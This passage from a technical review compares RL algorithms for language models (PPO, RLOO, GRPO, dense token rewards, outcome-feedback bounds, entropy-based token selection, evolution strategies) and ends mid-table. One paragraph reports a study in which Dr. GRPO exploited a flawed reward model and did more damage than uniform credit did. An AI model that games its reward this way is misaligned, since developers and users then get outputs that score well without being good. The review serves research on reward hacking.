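PPO is hard to implement well. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list more than 20 details they had to get right to reproduce OpenAI's original work on TL;DR. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is between the two rates that Ahmadian and colleagues tried. Summary quality rose with model size, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

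*REBEL* (2024), which proposes another algorithm without a critic, lists win rates of 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO on TL;DR with Pythia-6.9B. The RLOO figure comes from *Back to Basics* and the PPO figure does not, so the difference of 0.3 points means little. But this PPO result is ten points higher than the one in *Back to Basics*, enough to erase almost all of RLOO's lead on that task.

PPO's performance depends partly on batch size. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It finds that PPO needs normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Large batches helped most, especially in programming. With a batch size of 64, PPO could make a model worse at programming problems.

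Hugging Face ran its own comparison of RLOO and PPO when it added RLOO to its training library. Its *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes RLOO as competitive with PPO in win rate, a weaker claim than the one in *Back to Basics*.

PPO did better in some later experiments. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, trained LLaMA-7B on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions. PPO reached an average reward of 1.455 and RLOO −0.079. On TL;DR the rewards were much closer, at 0.218 for PPO and 0.202 for RLOO. But when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the starting model's, RLOO won more often on Nectar, in 36.0 per cent of comparisons to PPO's 33.5 per cent. On TL;DR, PPO won 56.5 per cent and RLOO 51.5 per cent.

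*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO on four models and three chat benchmarks. PPO scored higher in eight of the 12 cases, mostly by small margins. The largest gap favored GRPO, which scored 27.19 to PPO's 19.62 with Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the replies. Neither kind of credit assignment had a consistent advantage across these comparisons.

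Other choices can have much larger effects. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained using RLOO with three different reward models, and scored 69.8, 80.7 and 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter article, says that results normally differ less between variants of an algorithm than between popular preference datasets.

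*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also trains Pythia models on TL;DR, using Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that likewise has no critic. In a single run with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO raised the win rate from 46.4 to 87.3 per cent. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it won only 21.0 per cent of comparisons under a separate, stronger reward model, while a method designed to withstand errors in the training reward model won 60.0 per cent. In that experiment, exploiting a flawed reward model did far more damage than uniform credit appears to have done in any of the comparisons above.

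### Spreading a preference score over the tokens

The reward model's score arrives at the last token, so very little of it reaches the early tokens directly when PPO uses a $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a response of 100 tokens, the score enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{99}$, about 0.6 per cent. The rest of the score can affect that advantage only through the critic's predictions. Several methods divide the score into rewards for individual tokens so that feedback arrives earlier.

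*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the computation in the model's last layer. A token with a tenth of the attention gets a tenth of the score. A control version divides the score equally among the tokens. All three versions use PPO with the same settings. The table shows the average reward over the course of training.

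| Task and model | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| TL;DR summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, giving every token an equal share of the reward produced 0.66 of the total gain of 0.77, although equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. Attention made a large difference only for GPT-2, by far the smallest model.

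Text length also mattered. When Chan and colleagues made GPT-2 write reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, training with the score at the end became unstable and some runs failed, while training with equal shares remained stable. In the 100-token example, equal shares raise the direct weight of the score on the first token from 0.6 per cent to about 20 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the score reach early tokens directly instead of through an unreliable critic's estimates. Setting $\lambda = 1$ or using RLOO also does this, without dividing the score.

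Equal shares give later tokens less weight. A token gets credit only for the shares paid from its own position onwards, even though it also affects the size of the shares paid to earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, a token three-quarters of the way through a response therefore counts for about a quarter as much in the expected gradient as the first token. Attention shares also give later tokens less weight, but in a less regular pattern. Chan and colleagues prove that the best possible policy stays the same, though training takes a different path towards it.

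RED scores the response with the reward model after every token and rewards each token with the change in the score. On Nectar with LLaMA-7B, this raised PPO's average reward from 1.455 to 3.475. In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also tried dividing the reward among tokens by attention, which lowered the average from 1.455 to −0.428. They suggest that attention doesn't capture what the reward model responds to.

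They also added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the rewards' normal variation, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. PPO still did better with these noisy rewards than with the whole score given at the end of the response. This suggests that the score need not be divided accurately among the tokens, although the noisy rewards still contained the original signal. Shuffling the rewards among the tokens would be a stricter test.

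*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) takes token rewards from a second model, trained with DPO on the preference data. Each token's reward is proportional to $\log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it is positive if DPO made that token more likely. An ordinary reward model also adds a score at the end of the response. With Llama-3-8B, this method scored a length-corrected 27.00 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.47 for standard PPO. It matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data, though the DPO model had already learned from preference pairs.

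Zhong and colleagues then kept the DPO rewards and changed only their placement in the response. Giving them at the end of each sentence resulted in 23.77, and giving them all at the end of the response resulted in 21.09. In another version, they subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward, so that each response's total equaled the ordinary reward model's score. This version reached 27.52, which shows that the gain came from the timing of the rewards and not from a better total score for each response.

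RED and this last version work in the same way. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the reward model's score for the partial response, or the sum of the DPO rewards so far. Both methods keep the original reward at the end and add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each token, with $\Phi$ set to zero after the last one. The term from which PPO builds its advantages becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[V_\phi(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V_\phi(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

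PPO would compute this from the original reward if its critic were $V_\phi + \Phi$. Both methods are therefore equivalent to giving PPO a critic with some built-in information about partial responses. They help if the combined critic predicts the final reward better than the critic PPO would otherwise have learned. At $\lambda = 1$, $\Phi$ acts only as a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected gradient.

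Huang, Wang and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with a value model that they trained on preference data in advance and then froze. They used its predictions to guide the policy. This method had the best score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On held-out preference data with Llama 3 8B, the frozen model was 68.1 per cent accurate, compared with 60.6 per cent for the critic that PPO trained alongside the policy. That fits the view that PPO's critic is often the weak point. But the method also uses the value model's predictions in place of the reward model's score, so the gain does not come from finer credit assignment alone.

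These experiments mostly compare one form of PPO with another. Zhong and colleagues did not test RLOO, and their PPO baseline was beaten by SimPO, which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning and scored 25.46. Li and colleagues did include RLOO, and their results are the strongest evidence here for finer credit assignment. On Nectar, GPT-4 preferred answers from PPO with RED to the starting model's in 59.5 per cent of comparisons, against 36.0 per cent for RLOO. The benefit was less clear with LLaMA 3, where adding RED to PPO raised its wins from 38.0 to 44.5 per cent but also its losses from 25.5 to 31.5 per cent.

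### What developers use

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early projects built on PPO because OpenAI was known to have used a variant of it for ChatGPT. Developers of several later models report using methods without a critic. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the examples of RLOO for the chat model Llama-3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and GRPO for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The public record is incomplete because companies with closed models rarely disclose their training algorithms.

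*HelpSteer3-Preference* uses RLOO for the quality of its results, citing earlier work in which it did substantially better than PPO and DPO with similar data. With the best of the paper's three reward models, RLOO raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. The paper has no PPO run for comparison.

Developers more often choose REINFORCE over PPO because it uses less memory and time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, cites the memory saved. Hugging Face found that RLOO used 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Developers also avoid the instability of training a critic while the policy it must predict keeps changing.

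## The argument from deterministic transitions

Ahmadian and colleagues infer that, because transitions are deterministic, the problem reduces to a single choice among whole responses. This reduction is correct, but it only determines which policy is best, not how many samples a learner needs to find it.

### From tokens to whole responses

The argument has three premises. The first is that appending a token to the text fixes the next state. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both define text generation this way. The second is that a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a policy over tokens is also a policy over responses. The third is that only the finished response earns a reward. Together they let us write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

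$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

This formula describes a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and collects a reward, with no intermediate steps or states. The token-by-token problem and the bandit have the same objective, so the same policies are optimal in both.

The first premise makes a string of tokens a complete action. If a person replied halfway through, the model couldn't choose its whole side of the conversation in advance, so the single action would have to be a plan for every possible reply. The third premise ensures that the bandit version discards no feedback. If there were scores along the way, the sum of those scores would still define the same objective, but a bandit learner would ignore the individual scores. The KL penalty fits easily into the bandit version because the penalties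 on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole response.

Uniform credit doesn't require deterministic transitions. In a random environment, the probability of an episode also includes the probabilities of the environment's replies, but these don't depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient. REINFORCE is therefore unbiased in both cases.

Deterministic transitions also don't keep the gradient from being noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that accepting bias to reduce variance is worthwhile in a highly random environment and unnecessary in a stable one. But a language model samples its outputs at random, which affects the gradient just as an unpredictable environment would. The gradient in the ten-choice example was noisy even though the transitions were deterministic.

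The bandit version also ignores the overlap between responses, so two responses that share their first 99 tokens count as separate actions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many for any learner to try one by one. Real training doesn't have to, because the network shares its parameters across responses and starts with most of its probability on sensible ones. Neither property follows from deterministic transitions.

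### A lock with 20 digits

Deterministic problems can be very hard to explore. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a combination lock as its classical example. The right action at each step leads further along a chain, a wrong action ends the attempt, and only the last step gives a reward. Taking occasional random actions is a tolerable way to explore an ordinary bandit, but here the number of attempts it requires grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

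Suppose the lock has 20 digits, each 0 or 1, and shows only whether it has opened. Each failure rules out one of 1,048,576 codes, so the search may take that many tries. Zhong and colleagues prove the equivalent result for text. If only the whole response is scored, a learner choosing among $A$ tokens at each of $H$ positions may need $A^H$ tries to find the best response. Their proof assumes that the score of one response gives no information about the score of another.

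Now suppose that each failure also shows the first wrong digit. The learner flips that digit, and every digit up to that point is then right. There can be at most 20 failures, so 21 tries always suffice, and the average from a random first guess is 11. Learning the position of the first wrong digit supplies about 2 of the code's 20 bits per try, whereas learning only whether the first guess was right supplies about 0.00002 bits.

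*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the ordinary lock becomes easy once the learner can see that it has left the right path. A language model's state is fully visible, but the text has no label showing whether it can still lead to a correct answer. The paper's hard version of the lock also removes this label by assigning states to the good and bad paths at random, so a single visit doesn't reveal which path the learner is on.

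Even the silent lock is easy to open with a good policy. The table shows how often a policy opens it for a given chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance per digit | Tries that open the lock | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 1,253 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 2.8 |

The lock is equally deterministic in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the policy's prior knowledge. If we make the lock slightly random, so that each digit flips 1 per cent of the time, the policy in the last row still opens it on 30 per cent of tries, and the policy in the first row still needs about a million tries.

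Prior knowledge has to improve as the problem gets longer. With 200 digits, a policy that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time opens the lock once in about 28,500 tries. To get back to a 36 per cent success rate, it would need to get each digit right 99.5 per cent of the time.

### When totals reveal the steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the best theoretical case for outcome rewards. It analyzes how much a learner loses when a fixed set of recorded episodes includes only each episode's total reward, without the reward for each step. The method fits a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step, so that the rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to the observed total. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

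Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of episodes, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ the policy that produced the data. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Because of the factor $H^{3/2}$, $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$ to keep the bound fixed. Ten times as many steps would take a thousand times as many episodes, if nothing else changed. That is a lot of data, but the requirement grows far more slowly than in the silent lock, where each extra digit doubles the search.

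The remaining term, $C_{\text{sa}}$, measures state-action coverage. It compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, and takes the largest ratio:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h}\, \sup_{s_h, a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h, a_h)}$$

where $d^\pi(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ at step $h$ and takes action $a_h$. Trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the same kind of ratio for complete episodes. It is never smaller than $C_{\text{sa}}$ and can be exponentially larger.

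Now suppose the lock displays how many digits are right, but not which ones. The total is a sum of 20 separate rewards, each of which depends only on the position and the digit entered there. Random guesses contain any given correct digit half the time, so for the policy that always enters the right code, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, while $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576. The totals are enough to find the code in at most 21 tries by changing one digit at a time, the same maximum as when the lock shows the first wrong digit.

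In the silent lock, the last digit earns a reward only if the other 19 are right, so the state must record whether they are. Random guessing reaches the state where all 19 are right and then enters the correct last digit once in 1,048,576 tries, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$. Outcome feedback can therefore be nearly as good as step feedback or almost useless, depending on how the steps determine the outcome.

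The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, because a fitted function might give the first half of an episode too much reward and the second half too little, and still get the total right. Jia and colleagues do this using states that many episodes pass through. If two beginnings lead to the same state, either can be followed by any ending from that state. An error in one beginning can't cancel against every ending, so it shows up in some of the totals.

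### Why text loses the benefit

Text generation has no such meeting points. The state is the whole prefix, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. At the last token, the state and the action together make up the complete response, which gives

$$d^\pi(s_T, a_T) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

The coverage ratio at the last token is then the ratio for complete responses, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at least $C_{\text{traj}}$. It can't be larger either, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their theory to DPO. They suggest the theorem is more useful in robotics, where different movements can bring a robot to the same position.

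The guarantee still holds for text, but it's useful only if the model that writes the responses already covers the good ones. Suppose training produces a policy that writes like the starting model but gives only correct answers. The coverage coefficient is then one over the starting model's pass rate, because each correct response becomes more likely by that factor. It is 4 for a prompt the model solves a quarter of the time, and 10,000 for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that concentrates on a few responses can have a much larger coefficient.

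The simplest form of the guarantee also requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose. Jia and colleagues offer a more cautious method that discounts poorly supported estimates and requires the data to cover only the best policy. Both results apply to data collected in advance. Reinforcement learning on language models normally generates new responses as the policy changes, and Jia and colleagues leave that case for future work.

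### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also consider step rewards that a developer estimates by running a policy $\mu$ onwards from intermediate points. They prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, because maximising it leads to the same optimal policy as maximising the original reward. For text, this holds because the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change how the responses rank. With random transitions, the equality holds only on average, but the conclusion is the same.

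Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which using $Q^\mu$ as the reward, in place of the advantage, leads to a best policy that falls at least a third short of the true optimum. The multiplication example shows how this can happen. With deterministic transitions, the Q-value of each line is the chance of success after it, so the correct response gets a total reward of 0.75 + 0.95 + 1 = 2.70. If the model writes "240 + 42" a second time, the chance of success stays at 0.95 but the total rises to 3.65. The repeated line has an advantage of zero, so the sum of the advantages stays at 0.75.

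The theorem does not imply that advantage rewards speed up learning. If an algorithm credits each token with the sum of the advantages from its position onwards, the result is the outcome reward with a different baseline, as in PPO with $\lambda = 1$. Crediting each token with only its own advantage removes more noise but generally biases the gradient unless $\mu$ is the current policy.

### Lower bounds for outcome feedback

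*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the online case that learns from outcome rewards alone. The number of episodes it uses is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$, apart from a factor for the size of the function classes. $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the best coverage that any single dataset could provide for all the candidate policies. The guarantee assumes that the learner's function classes contain the true rewards and values and also meet a technical condition called completeness.

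For deterministic transitions, Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm that doesn't need completeness, but its sample bound grows with $H^4$ instead of $H^3$. For the silent lock, with the prefix as the state and every code as a candidate, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1,048,576, so neither bound guarantees a short search.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting step rewards first and then choosing a policy can fail online. In their example, the first step is worth 0.20, and the second offers a choice between options worth 0.20 and 0.19. A learner may instead estimate the first step at 0 and the two options at 0.38 and 0.39. It then picks the second option every time and receives 0.39 in total, which matches its estimate. It never tries the first option, which would bring the total to 0.40, so the error in how it divides the reward is never corrected. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting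 rewards and values together.

Their lower bound is much stronger. It applies to a family of two-step problems with known, deterministic transitions, in which the learner must find a hidden direction in $d$-dimensional space. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner sees a reward for each step, but if it sees only the total reward for each episode, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

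In this construction, the first reward rises as the learner's choice gets closer to the hidden direction, and the second falls by almost exactly the same amount. Each reward is informative by itself, but the changes cancel in the total, so the outcome is a success with probability 2/3 for every choice except the right one, where the probability is 7/9. From the outcome alone, the learner can only try candidates one by one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the dimension.

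The result proves that determinism alone can't make outcome feedback efficient. However, it is a worst-case result that uses rewards designed to cancel. The learner with step rewards also gets more information than the learner with only outcome rewards. When a checker tests only the final answer, there are no hidden step rewards to reveal. The bound therefore supports collecting informative step feedback where it exists, but it doesn't show that dividing the same outcome reward more finely would help.

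Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives another lower bound from the way the effect of an early step fades. The analysis replaces the exact text with its meaning, such as the claims a proof has established so far. Different wordings then count as the same state, and different lines of reasoning can lead to it. Emadi assumes that each later step shrinks the statistical difference between two earlier situations to at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of what it was. To tell two versions of step $t$ apart from outcomes alone, a learner then needs at least

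$$n \geq \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\, \Delta^2}$$

samples, where $\Delta^2$ measures how much the two versions differ immediately after the step and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. The bound also assumes that all later steps work in the same way under both versions. With a million samples and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a learner can evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta = 0.9$, but only about 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of samples extends the first figure by fewer than seven steps.

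Only determinism at the level of meaning matters here. If each meaning always led to its own distinct next meaning, $\eta$ would be 1 and the effect of early steps would not fade. Sampling prevents this because it lets a model recover from an early mistake or spoil a good start. Emadi places this setting outside the theory of Jia and colleagues because coverage here worsens exponentially with the number of steps.

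Emadi concludes that steps beyond the horizon require their own feedback. But a step whose effect has faded this much has little influence on the current policy's success. At the million-sample horizon, choosing one version of the step over the other changes the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If the only goal is more correct answers, misjudging one such step does little harm, although many small effects could add up. The case for step feedback is stronger if the steps themselves have to be valid, or if later improvements to the policy would make the early choice matter more.

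### Restarting from any prefix

Deterministic transitions, which permit the bandit reduction, also make fine-grained credit unusually easy to estimate. A program can save any prefix, return to it exactly and have the model finish the response several times, as VinePPO does. The average reward of these completions is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value, and the change in value across a token or step gives its advantage. A physical robot can't return exactly to an earlier state, and a simulator can do so only if it can save its complete state.

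With $W$ independent completions and a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is $V(1-V)/W$. In the multiplication example, the slip in the second line lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.05. With 16 completions started before the line and 16 after it, this drop is nearly six times the standard error. The correct second line raises the chance from 0.75 to 0.95, which is only 1.7 times the standard error. Halving that error would take four times as many completions. Restarts are therefore much better at finding decisive mistakes than at measuring small improvements.

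Emadi argues that correlation between completions limits how much extra completions help, and reports that 16 responses to grade-school mathematics problems were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. When we compare across problems, responses to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are harder than others. But completions sampled separately from a fixed prefix are independent. Emadi's own formula for that case has no such limit, so more completions keep improving the estimate of the prefix's value.

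On the silent lock, restarts can reveal the first wrong digit using only the outcome. Suppose a policy that gets each digit right 95 per cent of the time has entered a wrong code. We keep the first ten digits as a prefix and let the policy complete the rest. If the prefix is correct, the lock opens 60 per cent of the time, and eight attempts in a row would all fail less than once in a thousand times. If any digit in the prefix is wrong, the lock never opens. By testing longer or shorter prefixes, we can locate the first wrong digit in about five rounds.

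A policy that guesses at random gains far less. Even when it starts from ten correct digits, it opens the lock on average only once in 1,024 completions, and from one correct digit only once in 524,288. Restarts also depend on a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

Restarts also require generating extra text. Testing 20 points in a response with eight completions each generates about as much text as 80 full responses, since the average completion covers half the length. A developer could use the same compute for more prompts or larger groups with uniform credit. Restarts are even harder when an agent's environment gives random replies or has hidden state, because restoring the visible text no longer restores the whole situation.

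## The argument from a strong pretrained model

A policy that gets each digit right 95 per cent of the time opens the silent lock on more than a third of its tries. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned language model starts in a similar position, because at each point it gives most of the probability to a few tokens. The search therefore covers a small set of sensible responses, and tokens the model was almost certain to write add little noise to the gradient.

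Early attempts to use REINFORCE on text began with much weaker models. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) first trained their translation and summarisation models by supervised learning, because a random policy rarely finds good text in such a large vocabulary. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2020) found that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already close to the right translation.

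Newer models can fail in the same way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, but the model got only about 1 per cent of the training problems right and often repeated words. They had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct solutions from a stronger model before trying again.

### How many tokens are real choices

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.6 per cent of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20 per cent. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that one has a probability of about 99.87 per cent, while 0.672 is close to the 0.693 of a coin flip. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which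 set the direction of the reasoning that follows. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words or mathematical expressions.

An even choice between two tokens adds about 190 times as much to the average squared gradient as a two-way choice with an entropy of 0.01, so half of the tokens add almost no noise.

We can also use these figures to estimate the size of the search. If a fifth of the tokens have an entropy of at least 0.672, the average is at least 0.134 per token, or 13.4 for a response of 100 tokens. That corresponds to roughly 700,000 typical responses, compared with more than $10^{510}$ possible ones. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the same average gives more than $10^{580}$ typical responses. A strong model makes the search far smaller at every length, but the number of typical responses still grows exponentially with length.

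### Training only on the uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues tested whether confident tokens matter for learning by discarding the gradients from those tokens. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit and skips prompts on which the responses are all correct or all incorrect. Only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed to the update. The tokens kept from each response still shared one advantage. The table compares this method with ordinary DAPO, in percentages averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

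| Base model | AIME 2024: all tokens, top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens, top 20% | Six benchmarks: all tokens, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3, 34.6 | 25.4, 26.3 | 53.7, 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2, 50.4 | 38.1, 42.9 | 61.4, 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8, 63.5 | 45.6, 56.7 | 66.6, 70.7 |

With the 8B model, results were similar whether Wang and colleagues trained on the 10, 20 or 50 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Training on the 80 per cent with the lowest entropy gave much worse results. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the top 20 per cent again worked better than training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing.

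These results support the view that most tokens contribute little to learning. The gains with the two larger models are harder to interpret. Discarding a token's gradient gives the token zero weight, which changes the expected gradient without using information about the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that discarding these gradients helps the model keep exploring, since its overall entropy stayed higher. Responses also became longer, from an average of 5,849 to 7,227 tokens for the 32B model, and longer reasoning may have raised the scores.

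Later papers dispute how well entropy identifies the important tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu et al., 2026) proves that the information a token provides about the final reward cannot on average exceed its entropy. A token the model was nearly certain to choose therefore can't deserve much credit on average, but an uncertain one may also deserve none.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only uncertain or only confident tokens, from either correct or wrong responses. Training on confident tokens from correct responses helped at first, but progress soon slowed. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain tokens from correct responses to reach the same average accuracy.

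In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team let a base model write solutions and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy when the team chose tokens that training had made much less likely. Choosing tokens by entropy required clearly more replacements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to entropy, because the other criterion requires a model that has already finished training.

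In *Not only where, But when*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to using the same selection of tokens throughout training. They start with a selected group and gradually add the rest, which gave better results on Qwen3-4B than keeping the selection fixed.

### What training changes

Other researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-32B, which solved AIME 2024 problems in about 8 per cent of attempts before this training, 25.5 per cent after GRPO and 44.8 per cent after DAPO. More than 98 per cent of the next-token distributions hardly changed under GRPO, and more than 83 per cent under DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more.

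The same paper tests whether the few large changes explain the gains. The base model matched the GRPO model's accuracy when it used that model's choices for about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9 per cent. Matching the DAPO model took about 280 tokens, or 7.8 per cent. Conversely, replacing about 29 tokens in the GRPO model's responses with the base model's choices erased the GRPO model's gain.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result on 120 AIME problems. Using the trained model's token at 4 per cent of positions raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3 per cent.

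When reinforcement learning changes which token a model prefers, the new token is usually one that the base model already ranked highly. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that where the two models disagreed, the trained model's preferred token was, on average, close to the base model's second choice. In a small test of 30 problems, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the trained model solved 19 problems and the base model solved 20.

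A token can matter even if training barely changes it, because tokens the model already predicts confidently have very small gradients. DAPO did change some of the base model's confident predictions, however. Replacing tokens is a better test of importance because it measures the effect on accuracy.

But each replacement also affects everything the model writes afterwards. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the replacements nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. The trained model also chooses the tokens, whereas a model in training has to discover them from rewards.

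### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a more extreme test, because they assign no credit to tokens at all. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make 30 copies of a model and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy. Each copy answers the training problems and receives a score. The algorithm then moves the original weights towards the noise that led to high scores and away from the noise that led to low ones:

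$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$, $Z_n$ is that copy's score (normalised as in GRPO), $N$ is the number of copies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The formula uses neither token probabilities nor gradients.

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and evolution strategies beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven. They used only 30 copies, even for models with billions of weights, whereas earlier studies used 10,000 or more for models with only millions. Each method evaluated the same number of training samples. With Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies reached 66.8 per cent, PPO 55.1 and the better of two GRPO versions 54.2. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, which started at 0.1 per cent, evolution strategies reached 14.4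 per cent and neither PPO nor GRPO exceeded 0.5.

This advantage largely disappeared in a replication. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the original implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons on mathematics and reasoning tasks, usually by 4 points or less. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4 per cent and evolution strategies 53.0. GRPO had reached only 14.8 per cent with that model in the original experiments, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak GRPO baseline. The gap in the replication was much larger on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and evolution strategies 15.2.

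In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models below on grade-school mathematics and the last on harder problems. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and Pass@32 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. Scores are averages over six benchmarks for the first three models and over four mathematics benchmarks for the last.

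| Model | Pass@1: base, GRPO, evolution strategies | Pass@32: base, GRPO, evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0, 42.9, 41.5 | 80.2, 79.9, 80.9 |
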